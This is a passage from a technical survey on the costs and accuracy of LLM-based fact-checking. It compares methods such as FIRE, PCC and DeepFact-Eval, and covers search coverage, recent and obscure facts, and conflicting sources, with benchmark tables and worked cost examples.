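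As an example with invented success rates, suppose a program makes up to three attempts to settle a disputed claim, each with one search and one judgement, at about 5.5 cents per attempt. If the claim is well documented and each attempt has a 90% chance of settling it, the program needs 1.11 attempts on average and leaves one claim in 1,000 open. If the claim is poorly documented and the chance is 30%, the program needs 2.19 attempts and leaves 34% of claims open. The machine cost per claim doubles from 6 cents to 12, but the expected cost of human checks rises from under a cent to $2.57, so the poorly documented claim costs nearly 40 times as much in total. The real difference may be larger, because the example treats the attempts as independent, and a second search for an obscure fact often fails for the same reason as the first.

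Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, measured how much extra passages help when the answer is easy to find. They gave the small model Qwen3-8B questions with pools of passages that usually contained the answer. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, its accuracy was 54% with no passages, 78% with one and 84% with five. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, it was 24%, 61% and 66%. The first passage provided about four-fifths of the gain from five passages on TriviaQA and about nine-tenths on Natural Questions.

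Repeated searching also brings diminishing returns. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an experiment by McCleary and Ghawaly in which a search agent's accuracy stopped rising after about three searches. *AB-RAG* (2026) describes a system that keeps retrieving until its confidence passes a threshold. With its stronger model, raising the threshold on TriviaQA led to more retrieval without improving accuracy. The extra retrieval helped on HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from more than one page.

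### FIRE: a verdict or another query

If a model can already state a well-documented fact correctly, even the first search may seem unnecessary. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) presents a fact-checker built on this idea. At each step, the model reads the claim and any evidence found so far, then either gives a verdict or writes a search query, depending on its confidence. It can therefore give a verdict from memory at the first step, before any search. If it reaches a preset limit on searches, it must give a verdict using the evidence it has.

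Models often repeated their queries even when told not to, so Xie and colleagues ended the search when two queries or results in a row were nearly identical. On 631 development claims, this cut search costs by a third without making the verdicts worse.

The table compares the total cost of FIRE and three other fact-checkers on 559 claims from three datasets, using GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model of the time. Of the other three, FacTool and Factcheck-GPT write several search queries at once, and SAFE makes a fixed number of searches before giving a verdict.

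| Method | Model cost | Search cost | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | $1.49 | $3.67 | 2.3 |
| Factcheck-GPT | $1.28 | Own scraper | 4.1 |
| SAFE | $0.43 | $2.93 | 4.3 |
| FIRE | $0.14 | $0.20 | 1.3 |

Xie and colleagues report that FIRE cut model costs by an average factor of 7.6 and search costs by an average factor of 16.5 compared with the other methods. Its model costs were about a third of those of SAFE, the most similar method. With GPT-4o, a stronger model, the average reductions were smaller, at about a factor of 5 for both costs.

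A cheap model was good enough for most of these claims. On the development set, running GPT-4o-mini cost $0.19, while running OpenAI's o1-preview, then one of the most advanced models, cost $145.66. GPT-4o-mini's F1 was only one point lower on true claims and two points lower on false ones.

### PCC: four routes by confidence

FIRE relies on the model to assess its own confidence, and models tend to overestimate it. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, propose a method called PCC that estimates confidence in two other ways. *Certainty* comes from the probabilities that the model gives to "true" and "false" as its next word:

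τ = |p_true − p_false|

A model that assigns 90% probability to "true" and 10% to "false" has a certainty of 0.8. If its two most probable words mean the same verdict, PCC sets the certainty to 1.

*Consistency* measures whether the model's explanations stay the same under opposite assumptions. The model explains the claim several times as if it were true and several times as if it were false. A separate language model estimates how strongly the two sets contradict each other, from 0 to 1, and

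γ = 1 − average contradiction

Suppose the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that has learned the answer will generate explanations that name Canberra under both assumptions, so its consistency is high. A model that hasn't may generate explanations that support Sydney in one set and Canberra in the other. Vague explanations also score high on consistency because they don't contradict each other, so PCC uses both measures to choose what to do next.

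| | High consistency | Low consistency |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | Answer from memory | Search for the point on which the explanations conflict |
| Low certainty | Identify the missing fact and search for it | Search in depth over several rounds |

Wang and colleagues tested PCC on the scientific claims in SciFact, the FELM claims that require world knowledge, and HoVER, whose claims require evidence from several Wikipedia pages. The table gives F1 scores with GPT-4o, first for true claims, then for false ones.

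| Method | SciFact | FELM | HoVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | 68 / 55 | 60 / 64 | 44 / 56 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 62 / 52 | 67 / 61 | 42 / 58 |
| SAFE | 64 / 53 | 75 / 65 | 44 / 68 |
| FIRE | 69 / 58 | 77 / 63 | 39 / 66 |
| PCC | 72 / 62 | 79 / 68 | 52 / 76 |

The SciFact and HoVER samples had fewer than 200 claims each, so gains of a few points could be due to chance. The gains on HoVER are larger and more convincing. PCC also beat FIRE when both used the same search tool, which suggests that its better measure of confidence helped.

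The saving is harder to assess because the paper doesn't report how many searches PCC avoided or what PCC cost to run. To estimate the confidence, the model has to write explanations under both assumptions before PCC can decide to skip a search, and those extra calls could easily cost more than the search.

Dong and colleagues measured a similar overhead in a program that first asked the model to answer from memory, then used the model's confidence to decide whether to retrieve anything. Answering from memory took nearly as long as answering with one passage, so the program saved time only if it skipped retrieval on most questions. If answering from memory took 90% as long, for example, the program would have to skip retrieval on more than 90% of questions.

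### Consulting a second model in doubtful cases

A program can use the same approach to decide whether it needs a second model's opinion. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, sample ten answers from one model and calculate how much they differ:

inconsistency = 1 − average entailment

Entailment is the degree to which one answer implies another, from 0 to 1. The program accepts the model's answer if the ten answers nearly all agree, and marks it as a likely error if they differ widely. It samples ten answers from a second model and compares the two sets only when the score is in between.

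Xue and colleagues tested 20 pairs of models, all now old, on three sets of questions. They report AUROC, the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher error score than a right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, cross-checking raised AUROC by at most 0.07 to 0.10, averaged over the models it checked.

The program had to consult the second model on 72% to 86.5% of questions to keep 95% of that gain, and on 40% to 49% to keep 70%. Skipping even a modest share of these calls can be worthwhile when the second model is much larger, because checking a model of 7 billion parameters with one of 70 billion on every question adds ten times the original computation.

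The method uses no search, so it can only affect how many answers the program requests and compares. It also accepts an answer a model repeats consistently, even if it is wrong.

### What the skipped searches would have caught

Any method that saves money by skipping checks on confident answers has this weakness, because confident errors can go unnoticed. FIRE's results allow a partial test, since Xie and colleagues also ran FIRE with no search, and SAFE always searches. The table shows the share of false claims each method caught with GPT-4o-mini.

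| Dataset | False claims | FIRE without search | FIRE | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA | 56 | 48% | 59% | 79% |
| FELM | 85 | 36% | 44% | 44% |
| BingCheck | 42 | 57% | 67% | 69% |

On FacTool-QA, FIRE caught about 33 false claims and SAFE caught about 44. The difference was smaller with GPT-4o, at 71% for FIRE and 77% for SAFE. With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE cost about $3 less than SAFE for all 559 claims, a saving of less than half the price of one human check.

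SAFE also rejected about 11 more true claims than FIRE on FacTool-QA, so each method gave the right verdict on about 189 of the 233 claims. Forcing FIRE to search at least once had a similar effect on the development set, where it caught about six more false claims but rejected about 14 more true ones. Xie and colleagues examined 135 failures and attributed 16 to wrong facts in the model's memory and 30 to missing or inaccurate evidence.

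Searching can also make a model replace a right answer with a wrong one. Dong and colleagues tested the larger Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, using an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. Its accuracy fell from 68% without passages to 62% with five. The passages changed 9% of the answers from wrong to right and 16% from right to wrong. Skipping the search when the model is confident can therefore improve accuracy as well as save money, at least when the search is poor.

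Better search can reverse that result. Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* that web search raised GPT-4's F1 on PolitiFact claims by 13 to 20 points, depending on the version. Their system also outscored HiSS, an earlier method that searches only when the model is unsure, with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The two systems differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skipping searches.

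The confidence measures are still unreliable. Wang and colleagues calculated the average gap between confidence and accuracy for five models on three datasets. PCC's gap was smaller than the gap for the models' stated confidence in all 15 cases, but in ten of them certainty or consistency alone had a smaller gap than PCC, which combines the two. With GPT-4o on SciFact, PCC's gap was 33 points. The paper gives no error rate for the claims that PCC answered from memory, so readers can't tell how many confident errors got through.

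The program should search for every disputed claim, even when a model is confident, because a verdict from memory comes without a source and so can't settle the dispute. All the searches in the 1,000-claim example cost $4.60, so skipping some would save very little. Confidence may be more useful for choosing which agreed claims to check, although this would still miss errors that models share and state confidently.

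### When a claim needs deep research

Claims from research reports are often harder to check because no single sentence on the web confirms or refutes them. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepFact-Eval, an agent for checking such claims. It reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It then asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out, and repeats the process until it has enough evidence or runs out of budget.

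They tested it on 621 claims from 15 reports. All the methods in the table used GPT-4.1, and the agents' costs are estimates.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 58.5% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| GPT-Researcher, deeper search | 68.3% | $0.28 |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | $0.62 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, five claims at a time | 77.9% | $0.30 |
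| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 |

The reference labels may favour DeepFact-Eval, because experts revised them after reading its verdicts. Spending more didn't reliably improve accuracy, since GPT-Researcher did slightly worse with a deeper search. Checking five related claims together cut DeepFact-Eval's cost by about three-quarters but lowered its accuracy by 5.5 points. Disputes from one pair of answers, such as the two about Marta Lindqvist, would be good candidates for checking together because the same documents may cover them.

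Commercial agents can cost more. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research cost $2.22 to $2.31 per question, so the researchers ran it on only 100 of their 268 questions. Published costs for these products also go out of date. According to *Idea2Prior* (2026), OpenAI's documentation gives 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for two of its deep-research models.

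An agent saves money if the share of claims it settles correctly is greater than its cost per claim divided by the cost of a human check. The break-even share is 15% for DeepFact-Eval, at $1.16 a claim, and 31% for Sonar, at $2.31. Running Sonar on all 230 disputed claims in the example would cost about $530, more than the human checks it was meant to replace. Running it only on the 69 claims that a simple search left open would cost about $160, and it would have to settle 22 of them correctly to cover that cost. DeepFact-Eval would cost about $80 for the same 69 claims and would have to settle 11.

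The number of claims can also grow faster than the budget for checking them. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *VEX-Bench* that misleading articles cost an agent 3 to 169 times as much to check as they cost language models to write. A service that accepts claims from the public therefore needs a limit on how much it will spend on each one.

Some claims will still need a person, and $7.50 may not be enough for the hard ones. The DeepFact benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. Its PhD-level specialists got only 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims right when they worked alone. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable agents, they got 90.9% right. A second look alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because the experts never corrected a mistake that the agent had also made. A program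 should therefore send the person the passages it found along with the claim.

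## Rarely documented and recent facts

A search may find no support for a claim because the claim is false, or because nobody recorded the fact anywhere the search could reach. The second explanation is unlikely for the date Amundsen reached the South Pole, but quite likely for the later career of a little-known engineer. An empty search is therefore stronger evidence against a claim when *coverage*, the probability that a search finds support for a true claim, is higher.

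### What an empty search shows

Suppose model B claims that Marta Lindqvist later taught in Stockholm, and model A, when asked, denies it. Before searching, the program gives the claim a probability of 50%. A search sometimes turns up apparent support for a false claim, perhaps from a page about another Lindqvist, so assume that this happens 2% of the time. With coverage c, the probability that the claim is true after an empty search is

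P(true | no support) = (1 − c) / ((1 − c) + 0.98)

If coverage is 95%, this comes to 0.05 / 1.03, or about 5%, and the program can reasonably reject the claim. If coverage is 30%, it comes to 0.70 / 1.68, or about 42%, so the search has hardly changed the estimate.

When a search finds support for a claim, the probability that the claim is true is c / (c + 0.02), where c is coverage. This is 98% when coverage is 95% and 94% when coverage is 30%. Low coverage therefore weakens rejections far more than acceptances.

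The starting probability also matters. If model B is right about such details 80% of the time, an empty search lowers the probability that its claim is true from 80% to 17% when coverage is 95%, but only to 74% when coverage is 30%.

When the models give conflicting values, such as 1902 and 1904, the program can search for evidence supporting each one. The table shows how 1,000 such disputes would turn out, assuming that one of the two answers is always right and that the two searches are independent.

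| Which answer has support | Coverage 95% | Coverage 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right one | 931 | 294 |
| Only the wrong one | 1 | 14 |
| Both | 19 | 6 |
| Neither | 49 | 686 |

If neither answer has support, both are as likely as before. With low coverage, most disputes end this way and go to a person. The program also makes more mistakes on the disputes it settles, choosing the wrong answer in 14 of 308 cases, compared with 1 of 932 with higher coverage.

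### An audit of rejected claims

Automatic fact-checkers often give false claims and undocumented ones the same label. VeriScore, for example, checks each claim it extracts against web search results and marks it as supported or unsupported. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used VeriScore to compare five ways of training models to be more factual. None of the five fully reproduced its published results, so the researchers also examined VeriScore itself.

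Two researchers independently labelled 300 claims from biographies and other long answers, without seeing VeriScore's labels. They read up to ten web search results for each claim and decided whether the results supported it, contradicted it or were inconclusive. VeriScore has only two labels, so the study counted inconclusive cases as unsupported. Where both researchers agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had labelled supported but only 65% of those it had labelled unsupported.

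VeriScore wrongly rejected about a third of these claims, which had support in the search results. Some of the other rejected claims may also be true, because the researchers judged only what the search had returned, and it may have missed evidence for them. The share of rejected claims that are actually false is therefore probably well below 65%.

The audit is small. The two researchers agreed on 78% of the claims, which left 203 for the comparison. All the claims came from one 8-billion-parameter model and retrained versions of it. The test also included many obscure biographical subjects, about which a weak model makes many false claims.

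The share of claims that can be supported depends heavily on the source searched. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biography claims against a 2023 copy of each subject's Wikipedia article. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, while web search had supported nearly all the claims that the articles did. The share of the untrained model's claims that counted as supported fell from 35% to 14%, and the ranking of the training methods changed.

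If the web verdicts were all correct, the article's coverage would be about 40%, and a claim that started at even odds would still have a 38% chance of being true after a check that found nothing. But some of the gap comes from checking errors. In the audit, the Wikipedia verdicts were right on 76% of accepted claims and 78% of rejected ones.

Obscure subjects also make false support more likely. When asked for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa, one of the retrained models wrote mostly about Kiri Te Kanawa, a famous soprano. When asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, it wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. This second answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality because its claims were mostly accurate. If false support turned up 10% of the time instead of 2%, a claim with 30% coverage would be only 75% likely to be true after a search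 found support for it.

Some claims never reach the search. In two runs on the same answers, VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. A disputed detail might appear in one run and be missing from the next, so a program should extract the claims once and keep the list.

### Plenty of pages, no answer

A search can also return ten pages on the right subject without the fact in question. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, the source of the $7.50 price for a human check, shows how common this is with a collection called JSFactCheckBench. The researchers took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven models, and split the answers into 1,913 claims. Asked whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, one model falsely answered that there is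 normally a fee.

Three professional annotators separately judged each claim using a set of up to ten web pages from approved sources. Each judgement took about three minutes and cost $2.50.

| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 929 | 49% |
| Refuted | 250 | 13% |
| Not enough information | 559 | 29% |
| Impossible to check, such as opinions | 175 | 9% |

Only two of the claims had no pages to read, and the average was 9.4 pages per claim. Almost all of the 559 claims labeled "not enough information" therefore had pages, but no passage in them settled the claim. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the label, because if one annotator found evidence for or against a claim, that verdict overrode "not enough information" from the other two. All three annotators had to find no such evidence for a claim to keep the label.

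In some cases the evidence may have existed outside the ten pages. The researchers left out PDF files because reading them would have taken too long, and official reports are often PDFs. Other facts probably have no public record. Two examples in the annotators' instructions are the exact minute at which the baseball player Shohei Ohtani was born and a secret agreement known only from "sources close to the matter". Ohtani is one of the most written-about athletes in the world, so fame doesn't guarantee that every fact about a subject is well documented.

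The instructions also include an exception for claims that something has not happened, such as the claim that Japan's weather agency had not announced that extreme heat would begin in April 2024. If none of the pages mentioned an announcement, the annotators marked the claim as supported. This rule makes sense for a public agency, whose announcements are easy to find, but it would be unsafe for the claim that Lindqvist never taught in Stockholm.

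In one part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests of factual accuracy, annotators had to mark an answer as inaccurate if they could find no supporting information online. The rule does little harm there because every answer needed a supporting Wikipedia page, but a program that applied it to all disputes would reject many true claims about obscure subjects.

Models have more trouble than people using a set of pages like this. JSFactCheckBench tested six models on each claim with no evidence, with the passage the annotators had quoted, with the page around that passage, or with short extracts from up to ten pages. The table shows F1 averaged over the three verdicts.

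| Model | No evidence | Quoted passage | One page | Up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 44 | 69 | 57 | 46 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 46 | 70 | 67 | 62 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 49 | 75 | 67 | 62 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 49 | 72 | 63 | 58 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55 | 77 | 70 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60 | 75 | 72 | 71 |

When given the right passage, the models scored within 8 points of one another. When they had to choose among the pages, the gap grew to 25 points. The four small open models lost 5 to 11 points at that last step, while GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 lost almost nothing, so choosing a source may be mainly a problem for weak models. However, the extracts included the deciding passage whenever the annotators had quoted one. A real search may miss that passage, and the small model that Pavlíček and colleagues tested lost 17 to 29 points when they replaced small stores of evidence with full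 collections.

All six models were 4 to 12 points less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supporting details, although both groups had a similar mix of labels. The small models also did much worse when given the answer from which the claim came. LLM-jp-4 marked 54% of claims as supported when given only the claim, the date and the quoted passage. When also given the question and the full answer, it marked 93% as supported, despite instructions warning that the answer might be wrong.

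### Search-equipped models on rare facts

Early research on rare facts focused on what models remember. Mallen and colleagues found in 2022 that models did badly on questions about little-known subjects and that retrieval helped most on those questions. *RPDR* (2026) recounts that Kandpal and colleagues showed a year later that even larger models struggle to memorise facts that rarely appear in their training data. Models also tend to mix up such facts with better-known ones. Since most current models can search, newer tests measure whether searching makes up for poor memory.

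Search often settles disagreements about rarely documented facts when those facts are on well-indexed pages. *The FACTS Leaderboard* includes 1,884 questions that are hard to answer from memory, and it gives every model the same search engine. Many of the questions concern little-known subjects, and others require several steps. One asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency gave a special status to a drug identified only by its database number.

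| Model | Correct | Declined to answer | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | 4% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 9% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 17% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 22% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 13% | 73% |

All of these models now have newer versions. Three people had used Google to confirm that the answer to each question was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. The evidence was therefore available, and the models' errors mostly reflect poor searching or reading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer correct answers than Gemini 3 Pro but was slightly more reliable when it did answer, so it may suit a program that can send unresolved questions to a person.

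Local facts are harder. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) contains 14,782 questions about 526 US counties, drawn from official statistics, local news and local Reddit groups, which search engines rarely index completely. The researchers tested two models with and without web search, and counted a numerical answer as correct if it was within 2% of the official figure.

| Model | Other questions, no search | Other questions, search | Numerical questions, no search | Numerical questions, search |
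|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 35.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 56.8% | 12.8% | 12.8% |

GPT-4.1 scored 11 points lower with search on questions without numbers. It also began to decline questions, but only 7% of them, too few to explain the whole drop. Gemini improved by about 4 points. The paper reports a gain of 13.6 points, but that figure matches a comparison with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

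Gao and colleagues suggest that models differ in how well they filter out poor local sources. Both models are old, and some of the reference answers may be wrong or out of date because they came from Reddit threads. Newer models would probably judge search results better, but they would still depend on what the search engine has indexed.

The numerical results show that coverage depends on more than whether a record exists. Questions about figures such as a county's median household income or the number of ballots cast there in 2020 have official answers, yet neither model got more than 15.5% of them right. The answers are in public tables that a general web search may not reach. A program could get much higher coverage for such claims by querying the statistical database directly.

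### Facts that change

Two models can also disagree because their training data ends at different dates. According to the developer-disclosed dates listed in *ECP-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5's knowledge ends in December 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in January 2025. If a company changed its chief executive in mid-2025, the two models could name different people from memory, and each answer would have been correct when that model's training data ended.

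A model's disclosed training cutoff doesn't show how much the model learned about the last few months before that date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates where a model's knowledge ends by asking 1,713 questions that nobody could have answered before the news came out, such as when the actor Adan Canto died. It then looks for the date at which the model's accuracy changes. A program could use these estimates to identify disagreements that may exist because one model's knowledge is older.

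The remedy is to judge both answers at the same reference time. JSFactCheckBench uses the date the researchers collected the evidence, unless the claim specifies another time. The reference time often matters because 46% of the benchmark's 85 questions have answers that can change. For 21 questions, the answer could change within a year, as with whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app. For another 18, it could change over a longer period, for example because of a new law.

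Giving a model the date isn't enough, so the program also needs to use the date when it searches and when it selects passages for the packet. When the researchers added the reference time to the prompt, scores changed by up to 6 points, but the change was statistically significant for only three of the six models. Qwen3-Swallow's score with the quoted passage fell from 70 to 67.

Stale pages are the main danger with recent facts. After a company replaces its chief executive, many older pages still name the previous one, and a search may rank them above the few that report the change. Only a page published after the supposed change can show which name is current, so the program should record each page's publication date and give it to the judge with the passage. The date of the latest edit is less useful, since an editor may have corrected a spelling mistake without checking whether the facts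 were still true.

If the reference time is March 2025, a page from 2026 may describe a later situation, so the program should use it only for what it reports about March 2025. Verdicts also go out of date, so a program that stores settled claims for reuse should keep the reference time with every verdict. JSFactCheckBench's labels, for example, apply to the day of collection, and its creators warn that the benchmark will need regular updates.

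### Fresh news

Models usually need to search to answer correctly about events after their training, but they don't always do so. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025. One question was which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November. They gave each of five models its developer's search tools and let it decide whether to use them.

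GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the questions and got 83% right. Mistral Small searched on only 20%, but it answered 38 of those 39 questions correctly. On most of the others, it answered that it didn't have enough information. A program that treated that reply as a verdict would leave open a dispute that one search could have settled.

Time words in a question seem to encourage searching. About 58% of the news questions included a year or a word such as "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model as the share of questions on which it searched and answered correctly, minus the share on which it failed to search. They did not subtract questions that the model answered correctly and with good reasoning without searching. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a time word and 0.57 to 0.58 on the rest. Writing the reference time into every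 disputed claim might therefore make models more likely to search, though having the program run the search itself is safer.

The study is small and covers older, cheaper models. Each model answered each question once, and the researchers couldn't reliably tell whether two of the five had searched. The instructions also differed by accident. Most models' instructions included a sentence limiting searches to current or obscure information, but GPT-5 mini's did not.

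Searching greatly raises accuracy on recent news, but the size of the gain varies widely. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested models on 200 questions about events from November and December 2025. Most questions required facts from more than one article. The table shows accuracy with different limits on the number of searches.

| Model | No search | One | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
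| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10% | 49% | 85% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 54% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22% | 63% | 74% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21% | 30% | 61% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 6% | 27% | 30% |

With one search, the three best models in the table answered between 49% and 63% of the questions correctly, and every model scored higher with five. Most models gained little beyond three to five searches, and Claude got worse. Some of the low scores reflect technical failures, because several open models exceeded the search limit or used the tools in the wrong format.

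The search system mattered as much as the model. All the models in the table used the researchers' own search program. With OpenAI's search service, GPT-5.2 rose from 74% to 90%, but with Anthropic's, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82% to 40%. Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine why, because neither company discloses enough about how its service works. These results are a reason to measure the coverage of a program that settles disputes with the search tool it will use. The program could search for facts of the same kind that are already known to be true and count how often it finds support.

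Models also answered some questions correctly without any evidence. One question asked which American agency had struck a dock in Venezuela that smugglers allegedly used. Without web access, many of the leading models named the CIA, apparently guessing from the agency's long history of covert operations abroad.

LiveNewsBench probably overstates how well search works just after an event. It covers major events from Wikipedia's list of current news, with articles published up to 11 days afterwards, and excludes questions whose answers might still change. The researchers are working on a separate test for changing answers.

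In the first hours after an event, coverage can be close to zero. Reporters may not have heard about it, and even after they publish an article, a search engine can't return the page until it has indexed it. This *indexing delay* varies between websites and is likely to be longer for a small local paper than for a large news agency. If coverage is 5%, an empty search lowers the probability of a claim only from 50% to 49%. A fixed collection is worse, because it never covers events after its last update. For example, the 2023 copy of Wikipedia in the VeriScore comparison can't help settle a dispute about events in 2025.

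Old pages make the problem worse when the claim is about a change. Shortly after a minister resigns, a search for the current minister may find many pages naming the old minister and none naming the new one. The program should ignore pages from before the reported resignation and, if it finds nothing newer, return "not enough information" with the time of the search. It can repeat the search a few hours later, when more pages will be in the index. Waiting is unlikely to help with Lindqvist's teaching career, because the program would need a better source, such as the records of the schools in Stockholm.

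## Conflicting and unreliable sources

Even when the program finds current pages on the right question, the pages may give different answers. Sometimes one of them is wrong, and the program can settle the dispute by working out which. A *contested claim* is one on which credible sources disagree even after careful study, and discarding the worst source won't settle it.

A contested claim and an unreliable source can produce the same evidence packet, with one passage for each answer. To tell them apart, the program has to assess each source by something other than its answer. If it treated every dissenting source as unreliable, it would never classify a claim as contested. It can check how the source's information was obtained, whether the source explains its method, and whether the page really comes from the organisation named on it.

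### Three test cases

In an invented example, one model answers that a flood killed 212 people and another answers 340. The search finds a government register of 212 death certificates that list the flood as the cause, a university survey that estimates between 260 and 420 deaths, and a travel website that gives 2,120. The travel website links to the register, so its author probably copied the number and added a zero, and the program can ignore the website's figure.

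The register and the survey may both be right. The register leaves out people whose death certificates don't mention the flood, such as a patient who died when a hospital lost power, while the survey includes them. The disagreement may disappear once someone decides which deaths to count. But if a second survey with equally sound methods put the same total between 500 and 700, the claim would be contested, because the two surveys' ranges don't overlap.

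Attributions are often disputed because nobody recorded the event at the time. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of where the hot dog originated. Frankfurt and Vienna both claim to be the birthplace of the sausage it came from, and historians still debate the matter. A page from either city shows what the city claims but is only weak evidence that the claim is true. Another page dates the Chicago-style hot dog to the 1930s, which conflicts with neither city's claim because it is the origin of one set of toppings.

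When a news story is fabricated, only one side of the disagreement about it is credible. In August 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested whether ten chatbots would repeat the false claim that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The Decoder reports that six of them repeated it as fact. The story came from a Russian influence operation. According to TechBriefly (2025), the fake report imitated the Romanian news outlet Digi24 and used AI-generated audio of Grosu's voice.

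The fake report names an outlet and mentions a recording, which are normally good signs, so a judge would do better to look for the story on Digi24's own website than to rely on the text alone. If the story isn't there, the page is probably an imitation, and the judge should give it no weight rather than present it as one side of a debate.

### What each type of conflict calls for

Cattan and colleagues sort the relations between search results into five types and define the right way to answer for each. They collected 458 questions from earlier datasets, with an average of 9.2 Google results per question. Two annotators labelled each question separately and discussed their differences, and a third reviewed the result.

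| Type | Example | How to answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When the Titanic set sail | Give the answer plainly | 161 |
| Complementary information | Whether public transport is faster than driving in cities, which depends on the city | Combine the partial answers without presenting a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Describe the disagreement neutrally | 115 |
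| Outdated information | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage | Use the newest figure | 62 |
| Misinformation | When season 5 of *Prison Break* came out | Ignore the wrong source | 5 |

Only the third type is a contested claim. In the *Prison Break* case, one page gives the release date as 30 May 2017, but another shows that the season ran from 4 April to 30 May. The error on the first page seems to come from confusing the last episode with the first. "Misinformation" here covers honest mistakes as well as lies.

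Many apparent conflicts disappear when someone reads the whole page. For a question about when Toyota "first came", Google's search extracts gave 1933, 1937, 1955 and other years. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events, such as the start of a division and the release of the first cars. A program that sends the judge only search extracts will therefore create conflicts that aren't in the full pages.

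The same problem occurs within a single reference work. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) had people check about 11,000 claims against Wikipedia. For 15% of the claims, one section of an article supported the claim and another refuted it, because the answer depended on the place or the time. For example, the claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true for Britain but false for the United States.

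Models often find the right facts but handle conflicts between sources badly. With a plain prompt, the models that Cattan and colleagues tested included the correct answer 87% to 92% of the time when a question had one, but they answered in the right way on only 59% to 68% of all questions. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of these now old models, answered in the right way.

| Type of conflict | Plain prompt | Model predicts the type first | Prompt gives the correct type |
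|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78% | 75% | 90% |
| Complementary information | 83% | 83% | 95% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36% | 73% | 88% |

On contested questions, the model usually gave one side or leaned heavily towards it. On questions with a single correct answer, its most common fault was hedging. Telling a model always to be balanced would therefore correct the one-sidedness but worsen the hedging. Having the model first name the type of conflict helps, but even the best model named it correctly only 65% of the time.

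A language model graded these answers, and its grades matched people's on 89 of 100 examples. The researchers chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so the counts don't show how common each type is in ordinary searches.

### Several conflicts at once

A single search may return pages about two people with the same name, a page with a false date and an irrelevant page. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a test for this situation. It has 500 questions, each with one to three correct answers because the question could refer to more than one person or thing. For example, the correct answers to a question about Michael Jordan's year of birth are 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor.

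Each question comes with an average of 5.5 short documents, of which 3.8 support a correct answer. The rest are irrelevant or false. The false ones are real documents in which a plausible wrong answer replaces the right one, such as 1998 for Jordan's birth year. A response counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and no false one.

One method tested is a form of debate called MADAM-RAG, in which a separate copy of the model reads each document and defends an answer from it. Another copy summarises the answers and resolves conflicts, and the first copies may revise their answers over up to three rounds.

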